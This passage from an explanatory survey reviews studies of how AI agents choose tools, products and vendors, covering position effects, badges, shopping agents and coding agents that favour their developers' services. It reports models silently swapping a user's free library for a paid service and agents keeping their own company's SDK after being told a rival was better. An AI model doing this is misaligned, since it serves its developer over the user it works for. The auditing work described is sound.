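These findings are compatible if larger models are less affected by order but have stronger preferences for particular options. Qwen3 235B fits this explanation, with by far the lowest position score in the *BiasBusters* table but an about average provider score. Paruchuri and colleagues also used questions that mostly have correct answers, which a more capable model is more likely to find regardless of the order of the options. When two tools are equivalent, neither is the correct choice, so greater ability may not help.

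Instructions affect which tools a model chooses, but they are not an easy way to remove bias. Blankenstein and colleagues tried three versions of GPT-3.5's system prompt, one of them only lightly reworded. The changes altered which services the model favoured, drastically in some groups, but never removed the bias. Wang tested whether an explicit warning that some tools were commercial partners would reduce the effect of sales language. Claude chose the tool with the sales-heavy description 12 points less often, while the other four models hardly changed. An audit result therefore applies to the setup that the auditor tested, and a change to the system prompt is a reason to test again.

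Raising GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 2 reduced its average bias score only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.29.

### How an audit can go wrong

Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat part of their work after DeepSeek updated its model. They had been calling a general address that always served the company's latest model, and they discovered the update because their three runs disagreed. A single run would not have revealed it. Auditors can reduce the risk by requesting a fixed version where the company offers one. They can also repeat some of the first requests at the end of the test to check that the model's behavior hasn't changed.

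An auditor who reorders the list can also mistake the model's ordinary randomness for an effect of position. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore asked some questions six times with the list in the same order, as well as with the list in six different orders. Subtracting the rate of changed answers in the same-order test from the rate in the reordered test estimates how often order changes the answer, and the same check works for tool menus.

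A test with too few runs can miss a real bias. If an agent's true rate of picking a tool is 50%, an estimate from 100 independent runs has a margin of error of about 10 points, and halving that margin takes 400 runs. Wang reports the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. For the effect of order on identical listings, this was 8 points for GPT-5.4 nano on the 11 main tasks but 18 points on three tasks reserved for a final check, so the smaller test could easily have missed a moderate order effect.

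Repeating the same tasks more times does not make up for testing too few tasks. With equivalent but differently worded listings, nano's order gap was 47 points on the main tasks (95% interval 39 to 56) and 5 points on the other three (−12 to 22). The intervals do not overlap, so chance variation between runs probably does not explain the difference. An auditor who tested only those three tasks might have concluded that order hardly affected this model's choices.

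A strong position bias can also hide other preferences. In Li and colleagues' two-tool tests for placing an order, Qwen3.7-Plus always chose the first tool, whatever else differed, so the estimated effect of every part of the metadata was close to zero. With three tools, the same model's choices varied with the parameters. When a model chooses the first tool nearly 100% of the time, the test can't be used to measure the effect of wording. Testing longer lists helps, but the results also depend on which competing tools are included. When Blankenstein and colleagues cut a group of five services to two, Qwen3's bias scores varied widely depending on which two they kept.

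The wording of synthetic requests can bias measurements of tool choice. GPT-4 saw all five providers' descriptions when it wrote the *BiasBusters* requests, so it may have echoed some descriptions more than others, which could account for part of the link between request–description similarity and choice. Li and colleagues phrased the same coding request in two ways, giving a project's owner and name either separately or joined by a slash. When the request gave them separately, Qwen3.7-Plus strongly favoured the tool with two separate fields. When the request joined them, it leaned towards the tool with a single combined field. The other four models still preferred separate fields, but less strongly. An auditor who generates every request from one template could mistake such an effect for a fixed preference. Real users' requests are better where they are available, and otherwise the auditor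 should phrase each request in several ways.

Finally, *From Language to Action* (2026) warns that agents can pick tools whose descriptions match the task but that fail when called. Tests that record only the choice, like Li and colleagues' and Wang's, cannot detect this. Faghih and colleagues counted only calls with correct arguments, but this mixes preference with ability. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77% for the first of two identical tools and 0% for the second, and the 0% could mean that it ignored the second tool or called it incorrectly. Auditors can avoid this ambiguity by recording separately which tool the model chose, whether its arguments were valid, and whether the service returned a usable answer.

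## Measuring how shopping agents choose among products

A researcher can offer an agent two tools that differ only in their names, but products in a shop usually differ in brand, price and rating at once. Shops also add badges and decide what goes at the top of the page. To measure how much each of these affects an agent's choice, a researcher has to vary them independently, as Allouah and colleagues did in ACES, their mock online shop.

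### The ACES experiment

The shop sells eight types of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each type it displays eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to find a good product for someone who has given no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart.

For each run, the researchers shuffled the products and changed their prices, ratings and review counts at random. Nearly all the new prices were between half and twice the original. The researchers also tagged one to four randomly chosen listings as "Sponsored". They gave another listing an "Overall Pick" badge, which represents a recommendation by the shop, and another a notice that only a few items were left.

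The main tests in August 2025 covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 3,756 to 3,953 purchases by each model. The researchers left out reasoning models and optional reasoning steps because they expected shoppers to want quick answers.

Another test measured whether agents would choose an obviously better deal. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to buy it in 63.7% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 9.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. An agent choosing at random would fail in 87.5%. Newer models usually did better, but when one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to buy it in 28.7% of runs, compared with 6.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents noticed the better deal and still turned it down, explaining that they preferred the "standard" price or that the low one was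 probably a display error.

### Position on the page

The table shows how much being in the top row, rather than the bottom row, multiplied a product's odds of selection. A value of 1 means no effect. In late September 2025 the researchers repeated the August test, then added an instruction not to be influenced by position, and finally added a statement that the user was price-sensitive.

| Model | August | September | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price-sensitive |
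|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The top-row effect hardly changed for Claude and GPT-4.1 between August and September, but it grew for Gemini by more than chance would explain. Column effects stayed about the same for all three. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, where a product's odds of being chosen were about three times as high as in the rightmost. Claude favoured the two middle columns. Gemini chose less often from the two columns on the left, and a product in the second column had only about half the odds of one on the far right. If Claude bought a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would buy the same product about 22% of the time in the second column of the top row and about 11% of the time in the top left corner. A shop therefore has no single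 best position to offer sellers whose customers use different agents.

Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect overall. Allouah and colleagues treat the changes for Claude and GPT-4.1 as insignificant, although Claude's drop from 3.5 to 2.8 looks too large to be chance given their standard errors. Gemini changed more, losing its bias against the leftmost column but favoring the third column more strongly. The statement about price had a larger effect on the top-row advantage, perhaps because it gave the agents a clearer basis for choosing.

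Updating a model can also shift sales between products. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the final version clearly favoured those in the top row. A Fitbit watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points, although neither the watch nor its competitors had changed. The best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper also changed. A seller could mistake such a shift for a change in demand.

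To check whether position effects came from how the models read screenshots, the researchers sent the same products as a plain text list, much as a shop might supply them to an agent directly. The effects remained. The first product's odds of being chosen were 7.5 times the eighth's with Claude and 2.9 times with GPT-4.1. Gemini favoured the third product, at about twice the odds of the eighth. A later version of the study, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, also found position effects that differed between models.

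More reasoning may reduce position effects. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did. A low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection, but less than it does for people. Listings in the middle were the least likely to be inspected, a pattern absent from the human data. Position affected what the agents bought mainly at low reasoning effort. ACES left reasoning out, so its figures may overstate position effects for agents that reason at length before buying.

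### What a badge is worth

In the conditional logit model for Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025, the weight on the Overall Pick badge was 1.897. The badge therefore multiplied a product's odds by

exp(1.897) ≈ 6.7

If Gemini buys a product in 10% of runs, the product's odds of being chosen are 10 to 90, or 0.111. The badge raises those odds to 0.741, or a selection share of about 43%.

The weight on price converts this into money. For Gemini it was −2.190 on the logarithm of price, so multiplying a price by λ changes the product's score by −2.190 × ln λ. The badge exactly offsets a higher price when

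1.897 − 2.190 × ln λ = 0

which gives λ = exp(1.897 / 2.190) ≈ 2.4. A product with the badge could cost about 2.4 times as much and still sell as often. This figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment hardly ever raised a price that far. It also changed quickly. With the September weights, 2.183 and −1.957, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.

The next table gives the price change that would offset each feature, based on the August weights. For example, a seller whose product moved to the top row could charge Claude's users 113% more without losing sales, while a seller whose product received a Sponsored tag would have to cut the price by 8% to keep its sales.

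| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Overall Pick badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Sponsored tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Notice of low stock | −5% | −6% | −15% |

All three models were more likely to choose products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but they differed in how much each feature mattered. An extra tenth of a rating point counted for about twice as much with GPT-4.1 as with Claude. The low-stock notice had a clear effect only on Gemini.

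The badge had almost no effect when the prompt described the user as price-sensitive and told the agent to ignore position. Gemini's weight on the badge fell to 0.285 and its weight on price went to −6.612, so the badge offset a price increase of only about 4%. With Claude and GPT-4.1, the badge's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The shop's own recommendations therefore influence an agent much less when the user tells it what matters, though the agent may also pay less attention to ratings.

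### Why the Sponsored tag lowers the odds

With position and everything else equal, a Sponsored tag reduced a 10% selection share to 8.9% for Claude, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini. In the text list, the tag reduced the share much more for GPT-4.1 and Claude, to 1.8% and 5.4%. Gemini's drop there was too small to distinguish from chance.

Allouah and colleagues think the agents discount advertising but trust a recommendation from the shop. This fits the opposite effects of the two labels, although the experiment can't show what inside the model causes them. Wang found a similar reaction in tool menus, where a disclosure label lowered a listing's share by 26 to 29 points for three models.

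Advertisers may still benefit, because a product they pay to promote usually gets a better position as well as a tag. If an advertisement moved a product from the bottom row to the top, the August weights imply that, even with the tag, its odds of being chosen would be about 3.0 times as high with Claude and 2.2 times as high with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the tag would almost cancel out the better position, leaving the odds only 8% higher. ACES did not test whether agents recommend something because a company pays their operator.

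### Why different tests give different prices

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of listing features more directly. They showed an agent two products with the same specifications, rating and price, and added a sentence to one listing. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the agent chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the value of the sentence. They shuffled the order and ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Most of the seven are now old.

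By the same method, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% for models that respond strongly to price, far below the 17 to 113% that ACES found for the top row. This is probably because the two products were otherwise identical, so even a small saving was enough to settle the choice. In ACES, the products differed in brand and quality, and a small price difference was less decisive. The layouts and models also differed. An auditor should therefore not assume that the value of a position measured in one shop applies to another.

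When a test measures a feature's value as a price difference, a high value can mean that the feature strongly influences the agent or that the agent barely responds to price. For Amazon's Nova Micro, being first was worth a price difference of more than 80%. But when it chose between two otherwise identical products with no added sentence, it bought the one that cost 10% more about half the time.

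The experiment also showed a weakness in counting choices at equal prices. With GPT-4o, six different additions to a listing each won at least 95% of the time, so by that count they would seem about equally effective. But their values ranged from 1.6% of the price, for a claim of low stock, to 21.4%. A line saying that nine out of ten buyers keep the product won only 72% of the time against one saying that one in ten returns it, yet it was worth 22.3%. A test at equal prices would therefore rank the low-stock claim above this line, even though the line could lead a buyer to overpay by much more.

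It is harder to say whether agents are easier to influence than people. In ACES, the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested agents on pairs of products that varied in price, rating, order and short persuasive messages. It notes that such light nudges usually change human behaviour by only a few percent and suggests that agents may react more strongly and more predictably. But the human studies used different designs, and a fair comparison would have to show people and agents the same page.

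### What sellers can gain by rewriting a listing

Sellers can change their products' titles, though they cannot award themselves an Overall Pick badge. Allouah and colleagues tested how much a new title helps sales. In each of the eight product types, they randomly picked one product that the agent sometimes bought. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to write a more appealing title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then compared the product's sales over 200 runs with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same sequence of page layouts.

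The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. But the change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and model. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points.

The largest gain in share with GPT-4.1 was for a desk mat. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned the non-slip and waterproof surfaces later. The new one was shorter and put the size, the material and those two features near the front. It raised the mat's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. GPT-4.1 also wrote the new title, so it may have favoured its own style, though there was no significant gain with GPT-4.1 in most other product types.

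The new title may have had an effect even where the experiment found "no significant change". With 200 runs on each side, the test could easily miss a gain of five points, which would matter a great deal to a real business. The experiment also changed only one seller's title. If all eight sellers had rewritten theirs, some of the gains would probably have cancelled out. The rewrite used only true features, so the result measures the effect of ordinary copywriting, not of false claims or hidden instructions.

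### When sellers have agents too

In ACES, the agent sees every offer before it chooses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which offers arrive one at a time. Its simulation, built mostly at Microsoft, has assistant agents that shop for customers and service agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives priced offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

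The researchers measure what a customer gains from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. They set V at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $10 from a suitable restaurant gives a gain of $12. Buying it for $8 from one without live music gives a loss of $8, so the cheapest offer can be the worst.

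Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. First offers won 60 to 100% of the time, while third offers in most cases almost never won. The researchers put the first offer's typical advantage at 10 to 30 times. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, choosing the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

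The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57 to 67% of cases. The setup can explain the apparent conflict with ACES. The search results here were only a list of businesses to contact, and the purchase depended on who replied first. In a market like this, a restaurant could gain more by answering faster than by lowering its prices.

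Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if all the offers are equally good or if waiting has drawbacks, but it is a problem when a better offer is on its way, as some of the results suggest happens. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses, whose offers they then accepted too soon. An auditor could test directly whether agents accept too soon by making the best offer arrive last.

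### What agents read before they recommend

Agents that search the open web have to find products before they can compare them. From 20 to 30 May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, tested where ChatGPT and Gemini look. It asked each agent 350 discovery questions, such as a request for advice on a laptop, about electronics, household appliances, transport and accommodation. For electronics and appliances, it added 200 follow-up questions asking for specific offers with prices. The authority generated the questions automatically and checked them by hand. It queried both agents through their APIs with web search switched on, and recorded which sites each agent consulted and which ones ChatGPT cited. Gemini's answers had no in-text citations, so the authority could compare consulted and cited sites only for ChatGPT.

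ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 discovery questions (87.4%) but cited it only twice. The authority gives the citation rate as 1.0%, a figure that the trade publication PPC Land repeated, but it appears to have divided by 200, the number of follow-up questions. Two citations out of 350 is 0.6%. For the follow-up questions, ChatGPT consulted Reddit 171 times and never cited it. The authority understates this consultation rate as 48.9%, apparently because it divided by 350. Out of 200 questions, the rate is 85.5%.

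By contrast, ChatGPT consulted the French electronics retailer Darty 68 times in the follow-up questions and cited it 52 times. A user who checks the links in an answer will therefore mostly see where to buy a product, and may not learn that the agent also read Reddit, where anyone can post, including sellers. The records do not show how much Reddit influenced the answers, since an agent can open a page without using it. To find out, a researcher would have to remove Reddit from the search results and see whether the recommendations changed.

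The two agents relied on different sites. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which led it to more English-language sources. YouTube was Gemini's most frequent source for discovery questions, at 19.4%, compared with 8.6% for ChatGPT. Google owns both YouTube and Gemini, but the test was not designed to detect whether Gemini favors Google's own services, and the gap could also come from differences between the search engines. For follow-up questions, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87% of the time.

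The Autorité de la concurrence warns that its results are not statistically significant and should be read as an illustration, not as findings. It has published its data and code so that others can improve the test. It also notes that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini may behave differently from the programming interfaces, and that Gemini's website seems to draw on more of Google's own services. The method may soon need replacing, because agents that receive product catalogues directly from merchants will not run web searches that can be recorded.

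## Testing whether coding agents favour their own developer's services

Coding agents usually pick vendors from memory, so researchers give them a programming task and check which company's service the code uses. The researchers then compare that choice with what other models choose for the same task.

### What Claude Code picks when nobody names a vendor

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The requests covered 20 kinds of tool across four new software projects, and none named a product. A typical request was "i need a database, what should i use". Of the replies, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice. Stripe received 64 of the 70 choices of payment service (91%), and GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, received 152 of 162 in its category (94%). In 252 of these replies,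 about 12%, Claude Code wrote its own solution instead of using an existing product. It did this in 69% of choices about feature flags, which turn parts of a program on for only some users, and every time the Python project needed a login system.

These shares do not show that Claude Code is biased. Anthropic owns neither Stripe nor GitHub, so favouritism towards its own products cannot explain them. Stripe may be the best choice for a small web business, or the model may have seen more Stripe examples in training, and Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. In one reply, Claude Code said it chose GitHub Actions because the project's code was already on GitHub. An agent from another company might have made the same choices.

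The survey does help show where such preferences come from. Ong and Vikati used the same version of Claude Code and changed only the model inside it. When the JavaScript web project needed a library to connect it to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of cases. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a more recent library, every time. Since Claude Code stayed the same, the change must have come from the model.

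Ong and Vikati publish through Amplifying, which sells services that help toolmakers get coding agents to find and use their products. The company therefore benefits if vendors believe that agents' choices matter. Claude Code also classified its own replies, though a manual check of 50 that it had labelled as custom code confirmed about 80%.

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, came closer to testing for favouritism by sending the same requests to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two of the 12 categories included a product owned by one of the agents' developers. Anthropic had bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and OpenAI had bought Statsig, a service for feature flags. Claude Code made Bun its main recommendation in 19 of 30 replies (63%), compared with 4 of 30 (13%) for Codex. Codex made Statsig its main recommendation in 20 of 75 replies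 (27%), and Claude Code never did. Ignorance of the other company's product does not explain the gaps, because Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its replies about feature flags and Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of its replies about JavaScript.

Both agents' owners have a stake in the result, so comparing the two agents cannot show which one is unusual. The 50-point gap for Bun could mean that Claude Code favours it, that Codex avoids it, or both. Codex also had a good reason to keep Node.js, the established alternative, in one web project, because the hosting company Vercel still described its support for Bun as beta. Testing an unaffiliated third agent would help to settle the matter, as would testing older models that the two companies trained before they bought these products.

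### VIBench

In May 2026, Catal and colleagues at the universities of Zurich and Mannheim published VIBench, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in which a program needs an outside service, for example to store files, convert speech to text, send messages between programs or keep passwords safe. In every scenario, at least four of five ecosystems (Amazon, Google, Alibaba, IBM, and Microsoft together with OpenAI) offer a comparable service. The researchers group Microsoft with OpenAI because Microsoft's cloud sells access to OpenAI's models. They tested ten models from these companies, with three unaffiliated models as controls. They did not test any Anthropic models.

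Each scenario contains four small tasks. The models received each task in three forms: a plain description, a program with gaps to fill in, and a description followed by a list of suitable services. The 13 models answered every request five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code. Software then identified the vendor from traces such as the names of imported libraries. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 398 of 400 samples, but the researchers had refined the software on those same samples, so it may be slightly less accurate on new code.

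Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers, compared with an average of 28.2% for the three controls. The difference of +18.8 percentage points is the model's vertical integration bias (VIB), which measures how much more often a model chooses its own developer's ecosystem than the controls do. The table shows all ten models' scores for these direct answers and for a test in which they worked as agents.

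| Model | Developer | VIB in direct answers | VIB as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
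| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

In direct answers, six of the ten models chose their own developer's ecosystem significantly more often than the controls did. Every company had at least one such model, but models from the same company could differ sharply. Amazon's Nova Pro favoured Amazon, while Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon in only 11.8% of answers and Google in 44.7%. An auditor therefore cannot test one model and apply the result to the rest of a company's range.

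VIB also varied with the form of the request, and listing the alternatives did not reliably make a model neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a VIB of +30.9 with plain descriptions and −3.5, not significantly different from zero, when the request listed alternatives. For Nova Pro, the list raised VIB from +4.9 to +16.8. Catal and colleagues report that no difference between the formats is statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 34-point change.

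For the agent test, the researchers ran seven of the affiliated models and the three controls in OpenCode, an open-source wrapper that works with any company's models, and had them build complete ten-file programs. Four of the files repeated tasks from the direct test. All seven affiliated models favoured their own developer's ecosystem, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had favoured competitors in the direct test. For six of the seven, the bias was significantly stronger than in direct answers.

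The increase varied across models and request types, partly because the direct test included programs with gaps and the agent test did not. With plain descriptions alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's VIB rose only from +30.9 to +39.3. Most of its overall increase came from requests that listed alternatives, where the list no longer had any visible effect. Nova Pro's VIB rose from +4.9 to +51.0 with plain descriptions but fell from +16.8 to +10.6 when requests listed alternatives.

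All these scores come from tasks whose instructions required an outside service. Claude Code often writes its own solution instead of using a service, and VIBench cannot measure how much that would reduce the bias in practice.

### How far an early choice carries over

The other files in each program made it possible to test whether an early choice affects later ones. Four of these files did jobs that did not depend on the main service. In the messaging program, for example, they summarised message traffic, checked texts for unsafe content, translated texts and stored records. A developer could combine Google's messaging service with another company's translation service.

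Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file in 75.6% of runs. In those runs, Google also accounted for 90.3% of the services in these four files. The corresponding share was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but that is based on only nine runs, with a 95% interval of 44 to 100%.

There are good reasons to stay with one vendor, since the developer then needs only one account, one set of access keys and one contract. The scenario may also suit one company's services, or the model may favour its developer in every file regardless of what it wrote in the first. Catal and colleagues therefore checked how often the controls stayed with the same company after starting with its service. In matching cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed 91.7% of the time and the controls 45.2%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro also stayed significantly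 more often than the controls, by 30 to 47 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed 48.9% of the time, which was not significantly more than the controls' 46.5%. In one run, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all built a logging system on Amazon's cloud, but only Nova Pro went on to use Amazon for summaries, translation, safety checks and search as well.

The researchers also supplied the first file themselves to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro, and varied whose service it used. The later files followed the supplied choice 78.2% of the time when it was the model's own ecosystem and 50.3% when it was a rival's. The first file therefore influenced the models even when it used a rival's service, but the 28-point difference shows that they do not treat all vendors alike. Of the later files that did not follow the supplied choice, 75.3% used the model's own ecosystem.

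Models also sometimes replace services that a user's code already uses. *The Invisible Hand* reports a case in which a researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Seven models from 2024 or earlier replaced the user's service with another company's in 2.0% of 571,057 answers to requests that included code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%. The replacements occurred mainly when the models debugged code or translated it from Python into Java, and some services may not have had a Java version. Most replacements were unrelated to favouring a developer. In a small human study, 87% of participants did not notice a replacement and would have accepted the code.

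### VIBench's other checks

Catal and colleagues tested whether the agents' stronger bias came from knowing in advance that the program would need ten files, rather than from working as agents. They had three models write all ten files in a single answer, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43.2% of the main files this way, compared with 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon in 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent. Advance knowledge therefore explains little of the effect for these two models. GPT-5.4 Mini hardly changed, with 37.9% in a single answer and 43.5% as an agent.

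The agents might also have stayed with one vendor because they knew all the tasks in advance and planned the whole program around it before writing anything. When the researchers revealed the tasks one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash's persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5%, so some of the effect in the original test came from planning. But GPT-5.4 Mini still had a persistence of 87.2%, and Nova Pro's did not fall at all.

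List order strongly affected which service the agents chose. Across four models, they chose their own developer's service in 67.3% of files when it came first in the list and 30.2% when it came last. When the researchers left it off the list, the agents chose it in only 0.7% of files, although the instructions allowed them to use unlisted services. The headline scores come from balanced lists, so position cannot explain them. In a real product, however, whoever writes the list could raise or lower the bias considerably.

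Catal and colleagues repeated the agent test in a different wrapper, OpenAI's Agents SDK. Gemini 2.5 Flash's VIB was about the same, at +37.2. Nova Pro's VIB with plain descriptions fell from +51.0 to +26.2, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's overall score fell from +3.3 to −0.9. The bias therefore depends partly on the wrapper, even one with no obvious reason to favour the model's developer.

Treating Microsoft and OpenAI as one company also affects the results. If only OpenAI's own services count, GPT-5.4 Mini's VIB as an agent is still +15.0, but GPT-5.4's falls to +2.3 and is no longer significant. Before seeing the scores, an auditor should decide how close two companies must be for a preference to count as favouritism.

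With these checks, VIBench is good evidence that several models favour their developers' ecosystems more than unaffiliated models do, but it doesn't explain why. Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent, and that a model's choice of its developer's service may be technically sound. They also tested models in open-source or general-purpose wrappers, whereas many programmers use an agent built by the model's developer.

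### When an agent chooses an AI provider

*The Quiet Bundling* (2026) tested whether coding agents generally favour their own company's models when a program needs AI. It covered two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. The idea came from a university class whose teacher had used Claude Code to build a council of five AI models that answered questions together, and Claude Code always made Claude the chair.

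The researchers found no such favouritism in code review. They had the agents grade 25 pieces of Python code, which they had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's name on it, and both rated code attributed to a human slightly higher.

The result was very different when the agents had to choose a provider themselves. The researchers gave them 25 unfinished programs that needed an AI feature, such as sorting or summarising text, and recorded whose software development kit (SDK) they used to add it. An SDK is a package of code for connecting a program to a company's service. The programs contained no AI provider's code or access keys that could have suggested which provider to use. Claude Code used Anthropic's SDK in more than 80% of runs, and Codex used OpenAI's in nearly all of its runs.

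In another version, the researchers told each agent that the rival's SDK was faster and better documented, and added invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic in 88% of runs. When the researchers sent the same requests directly to Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, without the Claude Code wrapper, the model chose Anthropic in only 16% of runs.

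The agents also had to appoint an AI model as judge in 30 invented cases, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute. When they could name any model, both almost always appointed their own developer's. When the request recommended a competitor, Codex complied, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time, compared with 7% for Opus 4.6 without the Claude Code wrapper.

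| Claude Opus 4.6 when told that a rival was better | In Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's SDK | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed Claude as judge | 92% | 7% |

The researchers attribute the difference to Claude Code's wrapper, which includes a skill called claude-api, a set of instructions for working with Anthropic's SDK. In one run, the model cited this skill in its written reasoning as a reason to use Anthropic. The skill's description only specifies when to load it and contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic. Such a skill also has an innocent purpose, since a model with current SDK documentation is more likely to write code that works.

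The comparison shows that something in the wrapper matters a great deal, but it removed the system prompt, the skill and the agent's tools together, so any of them could be responsible. The reasoning from a single run is weak evidence for the skill in particular, and the model did not mention the skill in the judging test. Removing only the skill from Claude Code would test its effect more directly.

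The model may also have discounted the benchmarks as unreliable, since the same reasoning included the remark that they "seem designed to push toward OpenAI". The benchmarks were invented, and an agent that ignores unsupported claims about a vendor is harder to manipulate. By that standard, Codex's readiness to switch is a weakness. But discounting the benchmarks does not explain the gap between Claude Code and the bare model, which chose Anthropic in only 22% of runs even before the false claim was added. The claim lowered that share by just six percentage points, so the wrapper affected which provider the model preferred far more than how it reacted to the claim.

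The study also did not measure which SDK would have served each program better. For the few tasks where Anthropic had no equivalent to OpenAI's tool, Claude Code chose OpenAI. The published results do not include GPT-5.3 without Codex, so they cannot show whether the model or its wrapper made Codex easier to persuade.

OpenAI's products have since moved in a similar direction. Amplifying reports that Dots, a newer OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using outside services. Users may find this convenient because the app goes online without any further accounts, but database and hosting vendors lose the chance to compete for that app.

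### Why a model might favour its developer

*The Invisible Hand* found that the models' choices of cloud provider did not closely match market share. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%, but more than 30% of the cloud-hosting programs that the seven models wrote used Amazon and only 2% used Azure. A larger market share could lead to more recommendations by putting more examples in a model's training data, but it is only a rough guide to that data, since large companies may run a great deal of software on Azure without publishing any of it. Popularity cannot explain a positive VIB, because it should affect the controls too.

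A developer's choice of training data may better explain why its model favours its services. In 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service, Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's in eight, while most of the other models leaned towards Amazon. *The Invisible Hand* suggests that Google may have trained the model on good examples of its own services, by accident or on purpose. A company may include its own documentation, which it has to hand, simply so that the model can help its customers. However, the researchers could not inspect the training data, and Meta's Llama 3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon, so a model can favour Google's services even if another company developed it.

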